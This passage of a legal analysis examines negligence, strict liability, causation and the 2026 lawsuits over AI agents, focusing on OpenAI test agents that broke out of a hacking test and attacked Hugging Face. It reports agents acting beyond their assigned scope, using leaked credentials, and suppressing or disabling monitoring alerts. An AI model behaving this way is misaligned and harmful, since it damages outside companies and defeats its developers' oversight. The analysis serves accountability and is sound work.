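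One version of the doctrine applies if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Another applies if accidents of that type ordinarily happen because of negligence by people in the defendant's position. Ramakrishnan thinks the control test does little to separate careless AI developers from careful ones. The test works better for attacks during testing than for attacks by released models, because no user is involved during testing, though an outside testing firm could complicate the question of who had control.

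The other version leads to a harder argument because jurors have no long history of AI testing from which to decide what "ordinarily" happens. Several developers' agents attacked outsiders during tests in 2026. A victim would say that this shows the whole industry was careless, while a developer would say that such accidents happen even to careful companies.

Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine would give them something more definite. It adapts a rule from product liability, under which an obvious malfunction can be enough evidence of a defect to reach a jury. He suggests several ways to define a malfunction in an AI model:

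- The model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.
- It violated clear expectations of safety held by society.
- It acted against its developer's specific intentions.

In the milder version of his proposal, proof of a malfunction would allow, but not require, jurors to find negligence. In the stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

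Ramakrishnan's main reason is that serious misbehaviour by a model already suggests carelessness. He thinks victims should not have to bear the cost and uncertainty of proving it, which can lower a settlement or deter a claim. The doctrine would also help with a shortage of independent experts. Former employees of the big developers founded and staff many of the outside groups that test models, and some may still own shares in those companies. A victim could obtain all the relevant records and still struggle to find an expert willing to explain them to a jury.

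The obvious drawback is that victims would have less reason to investigate. Ordinary negligence claims can expose a company's internal debates and shortcuts, and the publicity may deter carelessness more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan replies that it is wrong to make an injured person pay for an inquiry that mainly benefits everyone else. He adds that victims will still investigate because evidence of serious misconduct can increase an award. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, also alleged that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing.

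His argument must be adjusted for attacks during tests. He infers carelessness from a malfunction because the developer either failed to detect a dangerous tendency or released the model despite knowing about it. But developers run tests to detect such tendencies, so bad behaviour in a test is not a sign of negligence unless it reaches an outsider. Under the definition based on the developer's intentions, the agent malfunctioned by attacking a real company instead of its assigned target. The hacking itself was not a malfunction if the developer had told the agent to hack something.

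The doctrine would make little difference to Hugging Face, which can cite OpenAI's published account of warnings and decisions. It would help plaintiffs most against a developer that kept poor records or disclosed little.

### When no safeguard is enough

Agents may become so capable that no affordable barrier reliably contains them. Some scholars think developers should then pay for any harm, however careful they were. American law already applies this rule, called strict liability, to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common use and its foreseeable risk of physical harm remains highly significant despite reasonable care.

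Weil supports strict liability because he expects courts to judge negligence too narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. He predicts that courts will similarly ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the system at all. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a victim could not name a precaution the developer failed to take.

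Ramakrishnan answers that the decision to go ahead can itself be negligent. He cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside an English ground. The House of Lords found the club not liable because balls were so rarely hit out of the ground. But Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played there without a substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all". He also thought it wrong to consider how difficult precautions would be, which would remove the burden term from Hand's formula. By that reasoning, a developer that cannot contain its agents should not run the test.

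This answer works well for a particular test, because jurors can compare the test's purpose with its dangers. It is less convincing for the decision to develop advanced AI at all. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide such broad questions, but he doubts they would excuse a developer for releasing a system it knew to be dangerous.

Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause when they receive only part of the benefit. A model that teaches programming well might also teach someone to steal from strangers online. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it might make the model less helpful to everyone. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would instead have governments subsidise beneficial kinds of development. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a developer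 with a general subsidy would still have the same reason to block a particular useful answer that might lead to a lawsuit.

Another of his objections concerns disasters that no developer could pay for. He imagines a company with $5 billion in assets choosing among three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The last column of the table shows the cost of each programme plus the company's expected liability, which can't exceed its assets.

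| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk of disaster | Company's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

Under strict liability, a purely self-interested company would choose the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced one if it expected a jury to accept that as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages. This comparison supports Ramakrishnan. But under Hand's formula, reasonable care requires the comprehensive programme, because it costs another $150 million and reduces the expected harm by $800 million. If juries required that programme, the company would be better off buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan himself concludes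 that liability cannot create enough incentive to prevent harm on this scale.

Existing doctrine also limits how much strict liability could help victims. Courts have refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous goods such as guns, because the danger lies in how buyers use them. The same reasoning would protect developers from many claims when users direct the misuse, but not when the harm comes from the developers' own tests. A hacked company with purely financial losses could not claim under section 20, which requires physical harm. English law has a related rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, but later courts have confined it to interference with land.

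Anat Lior, a law professor interviewed in Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, favours strict liability for now and expects negligence to replace it once the industry has found its equivalent of seat belts and airbags. She concedes her view is unpopular. Judges also seem unlikely to adopt strict liability unprompted. Douglas reports a study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI that found courts had mostly relied on existing doctrines.

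Legislators could go further. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it. This would apply only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* addresses disasters that nobody could pay for. It proposes adding punitive damages to smaller cases, even without malice or recklessness, so that developers pay for the larger risk while they still can. California currently requires malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, so it would have to change its law to adopt that proposal.

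## Can the developer blame the AI, a criminal user or the victim?

A victim who proves that a developer was careless must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm. American law divides this into two issues. Factual causation concerns whether the harm would have happened anyway. Scope of liability, the newer name for proximate cause, concerns whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct careless. A developer can dispute either by blaming someone or something else.

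### Would the harm have happened anyway?

The factual test in the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 240. Causation* (2025), an instruction for criminal juries, is that the injury "would not have happened without the act". Civil jurors ask whether the carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm, but it usually isn't one if the same harm would have happened without it.

The answer depends on which of the developer's lapses the victim relies on. Suppose Hugging Face complained that OpenAI let its hacking tests continue on 27 June 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on or after 7 July, so OpenAI could argue that stopping the earlier run would not have prevented the attack. Hugging Face would have to show that a proper investigation in June would have revealed how the agents behaved before the tests restarted.

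The restart is a clearer cause, because without it those agents would not have been running on 11 July. The lack of monitoring is also a strong candidate, since OpenAI says monitoring would have raised the alarm before the breach. But someone would still have had to act on the alert, and the on-call staff who traced an alert in June let the run continue.

Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a developer whose negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm is liable even if someone or something else contributed.

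Some harms that a developer's carelessness causes are outside its scope of liability. Suppose agents escape from a carelessly isolated hacking test, and an engineer driving to the office at night to stop them hits a cyclist. The carelessness was a factual cause of the accident, because the engineer would otherwise have stayed at home. But developers isolate hacking tests to keep agents from attacking outside systems, so a break-in at a stranger's company is well within the risk that made the test careless, while the cyclist's injury is outside it.

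### Blaming the AI

A developer might argue that its agent made an independent decision, for which the company isn't responsible. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the passenger $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyses the bill that banned this defence in California.

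The resulting law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section therefore covers users and companies that build products on somebody else's model, as well as the model's developer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), it applies to any civil action and to systems ranging from search engines to the most advanced models. It doesn't apply to prosecutions.

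TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the bill would in effect create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. The Assembly committee replied that the bill left the basis of liability unchanged. The Senate committee noted that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. The Senate later added a subsection that expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

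The line between the banned defence and the permitted evidence is unclear. The California Assembly's final bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), still describes the bill as an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably. But the enacted text allows evidence on foreseeability, and courts should give the text more weight than the analysis.

A sensible reading is that developers can't treat an agent as a separate wrongdoer, but can show what a reasonable company would have expected the agent to do. OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that its agents, not its staff, chose Hugging Face as a target. It could argue that nobody would have expected agents to leave such an environment, though what it observed in May makes that difficult. A developer also shouldn't be able to ask jurors to assign part of the fault to the agent, since that would be a form of the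 banned defence.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It bars an argument that had rarely been tried and would probably have failed anyway, so its main practical value may be to save victims the cost of contesting that argument in court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit LASST already relies on the prohibition in its suit over the Hugging Face attack. English law probably reaches a similar result without a statute. Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks developers are highly likely to be liable for their systems' autonomous acts if those acts are of a foreseeable kind.

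### When a crime breaks the chain

In directed misuse, section 1714.46 doesn't prevent the developer from blaming a human. A third person's crime can be a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier careless party of all liability.

To establish this defence under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must prove that the crime came after the defendant's conduct. The defendant must also prove that they neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit that type of crime.

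Blaming someone else's crime is no defence if that crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. In *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), a doctor allegedly failed to recognise that a baby's injuries came from beatings, and the baby was beaten again after going home. The California Supreme Court held that the later beatings did not automatically end the doctor's liability. Doctors are expected to diagnose such injuries partly to prevent further ones.

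The Restatement (Third) of Torts follows the same reasoning. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits somebody else's misconduct. Section 34 then limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, even if an independent act also contributed. If a developer carelessly releases a model without filters against hacking requests, those risks include a user breaking into somebody's computer, but not a user assaulting somebody with their laptop.

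A partner's mistake is harder to use as a complete defence than a stranger's crime. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), which deals with third-party misconduct generally, requires the defendant to show that a reasonable person would find the conduct highly unusual or extraordinary. Anthropic would struggle to show that its testing firm's failure to notice an internet connection was that unusual, especially as Anthropic had missed it too.

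Victims may also try to avoid the superseding-cause defence by suing over a defective product. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), somebody threw concrete at a truck, and the plaintiffs argued that its windshield was badly designed. The appeal court held that the trial judge should not have given jurors the instruction on superseding cause (instruction 433), because the thrower hadn't taken advantage of the alleged defect. A developer could argue that *Collins* is different if a hacker chose its model because the safeguards were weak.

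### Knowing that some customers are criminals

Every large developer knows that some of its users are criminals. Courts have considered how much this kind of knowledge matters in claims against gun makers and social media companies.

In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), shooting victims and their relatives argued that manufacturers had sold handguns so carelessly that they fed an illegal market. A jury found 15 of 25 manufacturers careless, but awarded damages against only three, to a man whose friend had shot him and to the man's mother. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty. It reasoned that there were thousands of possible claimants, that several sales usually separated a manufacturer from the criminal, and that the plaintiffs had no evidence that different marketing would probably have prevented their injuries.

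The court left open a narrower claim based on negligent entrustment, which means carelessly supplying something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. A manufacturer might have a duty to stop supplying particular distributors if it knew, or had reason to know, that they were consistently selling substantial numbers of guns to traffickers. General knowledge that guns reach criminals was not enough to create that duty.

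A developer that runs a model on its own servers is much closer to a criminal user than the gun makers were. The gun makers sold through distributors, and police did not tell them the results when tracing a gun used in a crime. The developer deals with its users directly and can cut off their access. The number of possible victims remains a problem for claimants.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of one of 39 people killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a U.S. antiterrorism law for aiding and abetting the terrorist group ISIS. The family alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS use their platforms for recruitment and fundraising. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered ISIS the same general service as everyone else, and failing to remove its supporters did not amount to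 conscious participation in the attack.

The court took the same approach in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), where Mexico accused gun makers of helping rogue dealers supply drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's comparison with *Direct Sales* (1943), in which the court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but the pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. It gave him discounts on his biggest orders and pressed him to buy more, although officials had warned it that such doctors were using it as a source. Mexico, by contrast, had not identified the rogue dealers or shown that the manufacturers treated them differently from honest ones.

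These decisions are less helpful to AI developers facing negligence claims, because aiding and abetting requires culpable participation in somebody else's wrong, while negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care. Mexico had to allege aiding and abetting because a federal law protects gun makers from most negligence claims over criminal misuse, and that law doesn't cover AI. But a negligence claimant must still show that the developer owed a duty, and the plaintiffs in *Taamneh* could identify no duty to cut off customers who used the service for illegal purposes.

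A developer might also have trouble arguing that it was passive, because an AI agent can carry out much of a break-in itself, whereas social media companies' algorithms matched users with other people's posts. This makes the developer's contribution more substantial, although it doesn't show that anyone at the company knew about the crime or wanted it to succeed.

### Warnings about particular users

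A developer that knows only in general that its system can be misused can learn of a particular attack during a single incident. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It had detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

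Before the detection, Anthropic knew only in general that spies might misuse Claude, unless its records contained signs that a reasonable developer would have caught. Afterwards it knew about particular accounts, so an organisation attacked through one of them a week later would have a better claim than one attacked before the detection. Anthropic could reply that it needed time to find the whole group and that it closed accounts along the way, and the dispute would then be about whether it acted quickly enough.

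Lawsuits over violence raise the same issue. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. If it had then restored the account, it could hardly have claimed to know only that some unidentified users were dangerous. The order did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

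Madison Askins, a bystander, was wounded in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT discussed mass shootings with the gunman, identified his weapons and told him when the student union was busy, but failed to flag the conversations for action. She quotes OpenAI's statement that when users are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to human reviewers, who can ban the users and may alert the police.

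If no person saw the gunman's conversations, Askins would need to prove that a reasonable review system would have caught them. OpenAI's description of its system could help her show that such a system was practical, but jurors would need to know what existed at the time of the shooting. She would also have to prove that intervention would probably have prevented the shooting. A prompt report to the police might have stopped the gunman, but a ban might have led him to use another service.

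British Columbia alleges that a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge could have been prevented if OpenAI had warned police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny. Another pending case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. A federal judge refused to pause it in April 2026. His ruling concerned the case's overlap with cases in state courts, not OpenAI's responsibility for the deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

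### When the model's weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with them and suitable computers can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't recall the model, close users' accounts or see how strangers use their copies. If it were later warned about a particular criminal, it could do little except perhaps tell the police or the likely victim.

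The victim would therefore have to show that publishing the weights was careless. Instruction 433 helps the victim because it concerns what the developer could foresee when it acted. If tests before publication showed that the model could carry out serious attacks, and strangers could easily remove its safeguards, the developer should have foreseen that criminals would remove them and use the model for attacks. Its lack of control after publication would be a poor excuse, because it chose to give up that control.

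The UK taskforce's approach is more favourable to developers. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or they had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. Someone suing a developer that had published its model's weights would probably have to show that the AI was obviously dangerous.

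*Hamilton* suggests another difficulty, because the plaintiffs there could not show how much careless marketing had increased their risk beyond the risk from all the guns in society. Similarly, if ten equally capable models were already public, the developer of an eleventh could argue that the hacker would have used one of the others. The first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability would have a much weaker argument. A court might also hesitate to accept this defence from later developers without good evidence, since each could otherwise escape liability by pointing to the others.

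### Section 230 and free speech

Developers can also invoke two federal protections for speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that others provided. It fits a website hosting users' posts better than a model that generates its own output, though the Supreme Court declined to define the law's reach in 2023 (Paul, Weiss, 2023). Claimants often try to avoid section 230 by attacking a product's design instead of its content, and Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* traces this strategy through verdicts against Meta in March 2026. Developers may separately argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. Some claims have so far survived early challenges. A federal judge let a suit over a teenager's death proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, and indicated that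 AI systems can be products, according to the Center for Humane Technology, which welcomed the ruling. A Delaware judge allowed a defamation claim over Google's Bard chatbot to continue (Claims Journal, 2026). Both protections should matter less when an agent breaks into a computer, because the victim's complaint is about the intrusion rather than published words.

### Blaming the victim

A hacked company may have left a known flaw unrepaired or let its passwords leak. California's general negligence statute makes people responsible for harm caused by their carelessness "except so far as" the victim's own lack of care contributed to it. Since *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), a victim's carelessness has reduced their compensation in proportion to their share of the fault but has not barred the claim.

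Suppose a company loses $1 million after AI agents enter its systems through a flaw the company should have repaired months earlier. If jurors assign 70 percent of the fault to the developer and 30 percent to the company, the company recovers $700,000. If they assign only 30 percent to the developer, the company still recovers $300,000.

The developer must show that the victim's lapse contributed to the harm. For example, a security flaw that the victim failed to fix is irrelevant if the agents got in with a stolen password. It also matters whose lapse it was. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials. If individual users leaked them, Hugging Face would be at fault only if it should have noticed the leak or limited the damage.

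Jurors might reasonably assign the victim only a small share of the blame even when its security was poor, since developers isolate hacking tests because many outside computers have flaws. But companies already have to protect themselves against human hackers, so they can't blame a developer for the whole loss merely because an AI agent found the flaw first. The standard for reasonable security should depend partly on the victim's resources and be higher for a technology company than for a small clinic.

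Another defendant may also be at fault. In California, defendants who share responsibility for an economic loss are generally each liable for the full amount the victim can recover, and can seek contributions from one another. For non-economic losses such as pain, Civil Code section 1431.2 makes each defendant liable only for its own share. The following examples divide an economic loss of $1 million, assuming the developer owed a duty to prevent it.

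| Who was at fault | Victim can recover | Developer may have to pay initially |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 70%, victim 30% | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Developer 50%, testing firm 20%, victim 30% | $700,000 | $700,000, then seek $200,000 from the testing firm |
| Criminal user 60%, developer 10%, victim 30% | $700,000 | $700,000, then seek $600,000 from the criminal |

In the last example, the developer might have to pay seven times its share of the damages because the criminal has disappeared or has no money. A developer sued over directed misuse would therefore rather prove that the crime was a superseding cause and owe nothing.

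## What do the lawsuits of 2026 claim?

Nonprofits and the state, not Hugging Face itself, filed the first California lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. Four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. All three cases are in San Francisco Superior Court. By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on any of the claims.

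None of the three lawsuits appears to rest on negligence. The captions of the two November complaints list the laws the plaintiffs rely on. Both cite California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and the state's also cites a public nuisance statute. LASST sued under the UCL too. Captions are not conclusive, but the remedies sought are consistent with claims other than negligence. The nonprofits want court orders, and the state wants court orders, penalties and profits. No plaintiff seeks compensation for a break-in, because the agents did not break into the plaintiffs' computers.

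The table compares the main civil routes, including two hacking laws: California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) and the federal CFAA. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something.

| Route | Who can sue | State of mind required | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A person who suffered harm that the law compensates | None beyond carelessness | Compensation |
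| CDAFA | The owner or lessee of the computer or data | Knowing access, or knowingly causing access | Compensation, an injunction |
| CFAA | A person who suffered damage or loss, usually of at least $5,000 | Intentional access, for most claims | Compensation, an injunction |
| UCL | Public prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Depends on the law that was broken | An injunction, return of money; penalties only in public prosecutors' cases |
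| Public nuisance | Public authorities, and private parties with a special injury | Knowledge of the hazard, in the leading case on dangerous products | An order to end the nuisance |

### LASST's suit against OpenAI

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the CDAFA, but only the owner or lessee of a computer or data can sue under that law directly. The UCL offers a way around this limit. It lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can count as unlawful even if the plaintiff has no right to enforce the law it breaks. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private organisation use the UCL against a supermarket chain accused of selling cigarettes to children, even though the criminal law on such sales gave the organisation no right to sue.

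Voters narrowed access to the UCL in 2004, and a private plaintiff now has standing to sue only if it has lost money or property because of the practice. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to explaining the attack to regulators, civil society and the public, and that it has given three briefings.

That may be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that diverting resources in this way can count as a loss if the organisation was pursuing its existing mission and was not preparing for the lawsuit. OpenAI can argue that briefing people about AI accidents is LASST's ordinary work and therefore not a loss. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of similar spending in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic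 Medicine* (2024), but that decision concerned access to federal courts and does not bind California courts.

If LASST has standing, its next difficulty is the word "knowingly". Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports two separate allegations by LASST: that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

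The allegation about the agents has some factual support, since some agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was out of scope. But it is doubtful that the law treats a company as knowing whatever its software has worked out. LASST relies on section 1714.46, which bars defendants in California from blaming the AI, but removing that defence does not establish the knowledge that LASST has to prove. The section also refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that it does not apply because the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

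The allegation about employees is more conventional but harder to support with the published facts. OpenAI says nobody there knew its agents were inside Hugging Face until days after the break-in. LASST would therefore need the court to accept more general knowledge, such as awareness that agents were entering outsiders' computers. Its best evidence is the sighting in late May, but an agent can go online without OpenAI's permission and still not enter anyone's computer without the owner's permission.

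LASST also complains that OpenAI switched off safeguards and gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Those decisions would be direct evidence of breach in a negligence case, but under the CDAFA they help LASST only if they show what OpenAI knew.

LASST's claim that OpenAI's practices are unfair avoids this problem, because a practice can be unfair without breaking another law. LASST argues that OpenAI places the burden of its unsafe decisions on other people, and cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority. California's courts have not agreed on one test of unfairness. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, and that test would lead to much the same argument as Hand's formula.

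*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST is seeking court orders rather than damages. One would stop OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. That order might not have prevented the July attack if nobody at OpenAI knew about it while it was happening. LASST also wants a broader ban on unlawful or unfair business practices, but judges are often reluctant to order a defendant simply to obey the law. An order that required live monitoring or a pause after an escape would be easier to enforce.

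LASST must also show that the danger continues, since an injunction concerns future conduct. It points to other attacks that came to light after July and argues that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again. OpenAI accepts that the Hugging Face attack was serious and says it has taken a series of steps in response, but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### The suit to freeze frontier AI

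The November coalition consists of Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. It wants a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models at all five companies, a far more ambitious aim than LASST's. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of the coalition's lawyers. Bot Mutiny reports that the coalition challenges five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and the development of AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

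The coalition draws much of its case about what the developers knew from the companies' own warnings. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the developers know their systems do not consistently act as intended and that there is no reliable way to control them. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on AI that could "permanently destroy humanity".

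These statements make it hard for the companies to say they never considered a catastrophe, but they are much weaker evidence that a company knew a particular test would lead to a break-in. The coalition's recent examples are more specific. Besides the attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian portal, it mentions an attempt to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, a false report to the Philadelphia police and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote count data. All five incidents involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the coalition will need other evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

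A larger obstacle to the coalition's legal argument is that no California statute expressly forbids a company to build superhuman AI. The coalition must therefore find some other law that the work breaks or persuade a judge that the work is unfair. The developers can answer that California's legislature considered the dangers in SB 53 and chose to require safety frameworks rather than a halt to development. Judges may also refuse an injunction under the UCL if it would require them to decide complex policy questions that legislators or regulators are better placed to decide. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeal court declined for that reason to supervise staffing levels in nursing homes. Halting work at five of the world's largest AI developers would be a much greater intervention.

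No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, the day after the suit began.

### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight and misled people about its precautions. He does not have to show that he lost money or property, because the UCL lets the Attorney General sue on behalf of the public. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the incident.

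The state's other legal basis is public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as blocking a public road. The interference must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Hugging Face's right to keep intruders off its servers looks more like a private right, so the state has to describe the harm more broadly. It alleges that OpenAI's testing threatens "any computer or network connected to the internet".

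The state has some support from *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeal court upheld much of an order requiring three companies to pay for removing lead paint from older homes. The companies objected that the inside of a house is private, but the court treated housing as an essential community resource, comparable to water and electricity. The state could make the same argument about the internet. The court also relied on evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous, so OpenAI's knowledge matters here too.

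But the paint was still on the walls, whereas the July attack is over, so the state has to prove that OpenAI's testing remains dangerous. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure undermines any claim that better monitoring has solved the problem, although OpenAI can point out that it found and published the weakness itself.

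Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. Private plaintiffs can generally recover only money they lost to the defendant, but since 2024 the Attorney General has been able to claim a company's profits from unfair competition.

Penalties under the UCL can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control once, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement. In a case about pelvic implants, a California court counted Johnson & Johnson's deceptive communications individually, and an appeal court approved about $302 million in penalties in 2022. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards may lead to larger penalties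 than his allegations about the attack.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. His point about other labs resembles a defence based on industry custom but doesn't show that the testing was safe. It is a stronger argument against the proposed remedy, because an order binding only OpenAI would leave its competitors free to run similar tests.

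### Florida's negligence claim

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI and Sam Altman Face First State Lawsuit Over AI Safety* (2026), the claims include negligence, product liability, deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

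Negligence fits that dispute better because it is partly about injuries to people who used a product. Those users dealt with OpenAI directly, and the economic loss rule does not bar claims for physical injury. LASST's staff time is a purely financial loss, so if LASST had sued in negligence, it would have needed to explain why OpenAI owed a duty to protect the budget of an organisation it had never dealt with.

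The orders Florida wants also mainly concern ChatGPT. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists limits on collecting children's data and an end to claims that the chatbot is safe. The case became more like the Californian cases on 28 September, when Florida asked for a temporary injunction against developing models without independent oversight.

OpenAI might answer the negligence claim as it has answered a private lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University. In that case, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be much less useful after a test-time attack, which involves no outside criminal.

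### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action, which he attributed to "structural reasons". One possible reason is that OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, and Hugging Face's business depends on good relations with companies that build AI. Another is that a lawsuit would let OpenAI demand records about Hugging Face's own security, including how the agents were able to use leaked logins. If Hugging Face's main loss was a few weeks of staff time, a long case might also cost more than it recovered. The two companies may also have settled privately, though neither has announced a settlement.

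Hugging Face can still change its mind about suing over the July attack. It generally has two years to sue under the CFAA and three under the CDAFA, so its claims should remain available until at least July 2028.

Negligence would be the easiest claim to prove on the facts. OpenAI has admitted the warnings, the restart and the missing monitoring, and Hugging Face would not have to show that anyone intended or knew about the break-in. But the economic loss rule may well prevent Hugging Face from recovering the cost of the investigation and repairs.

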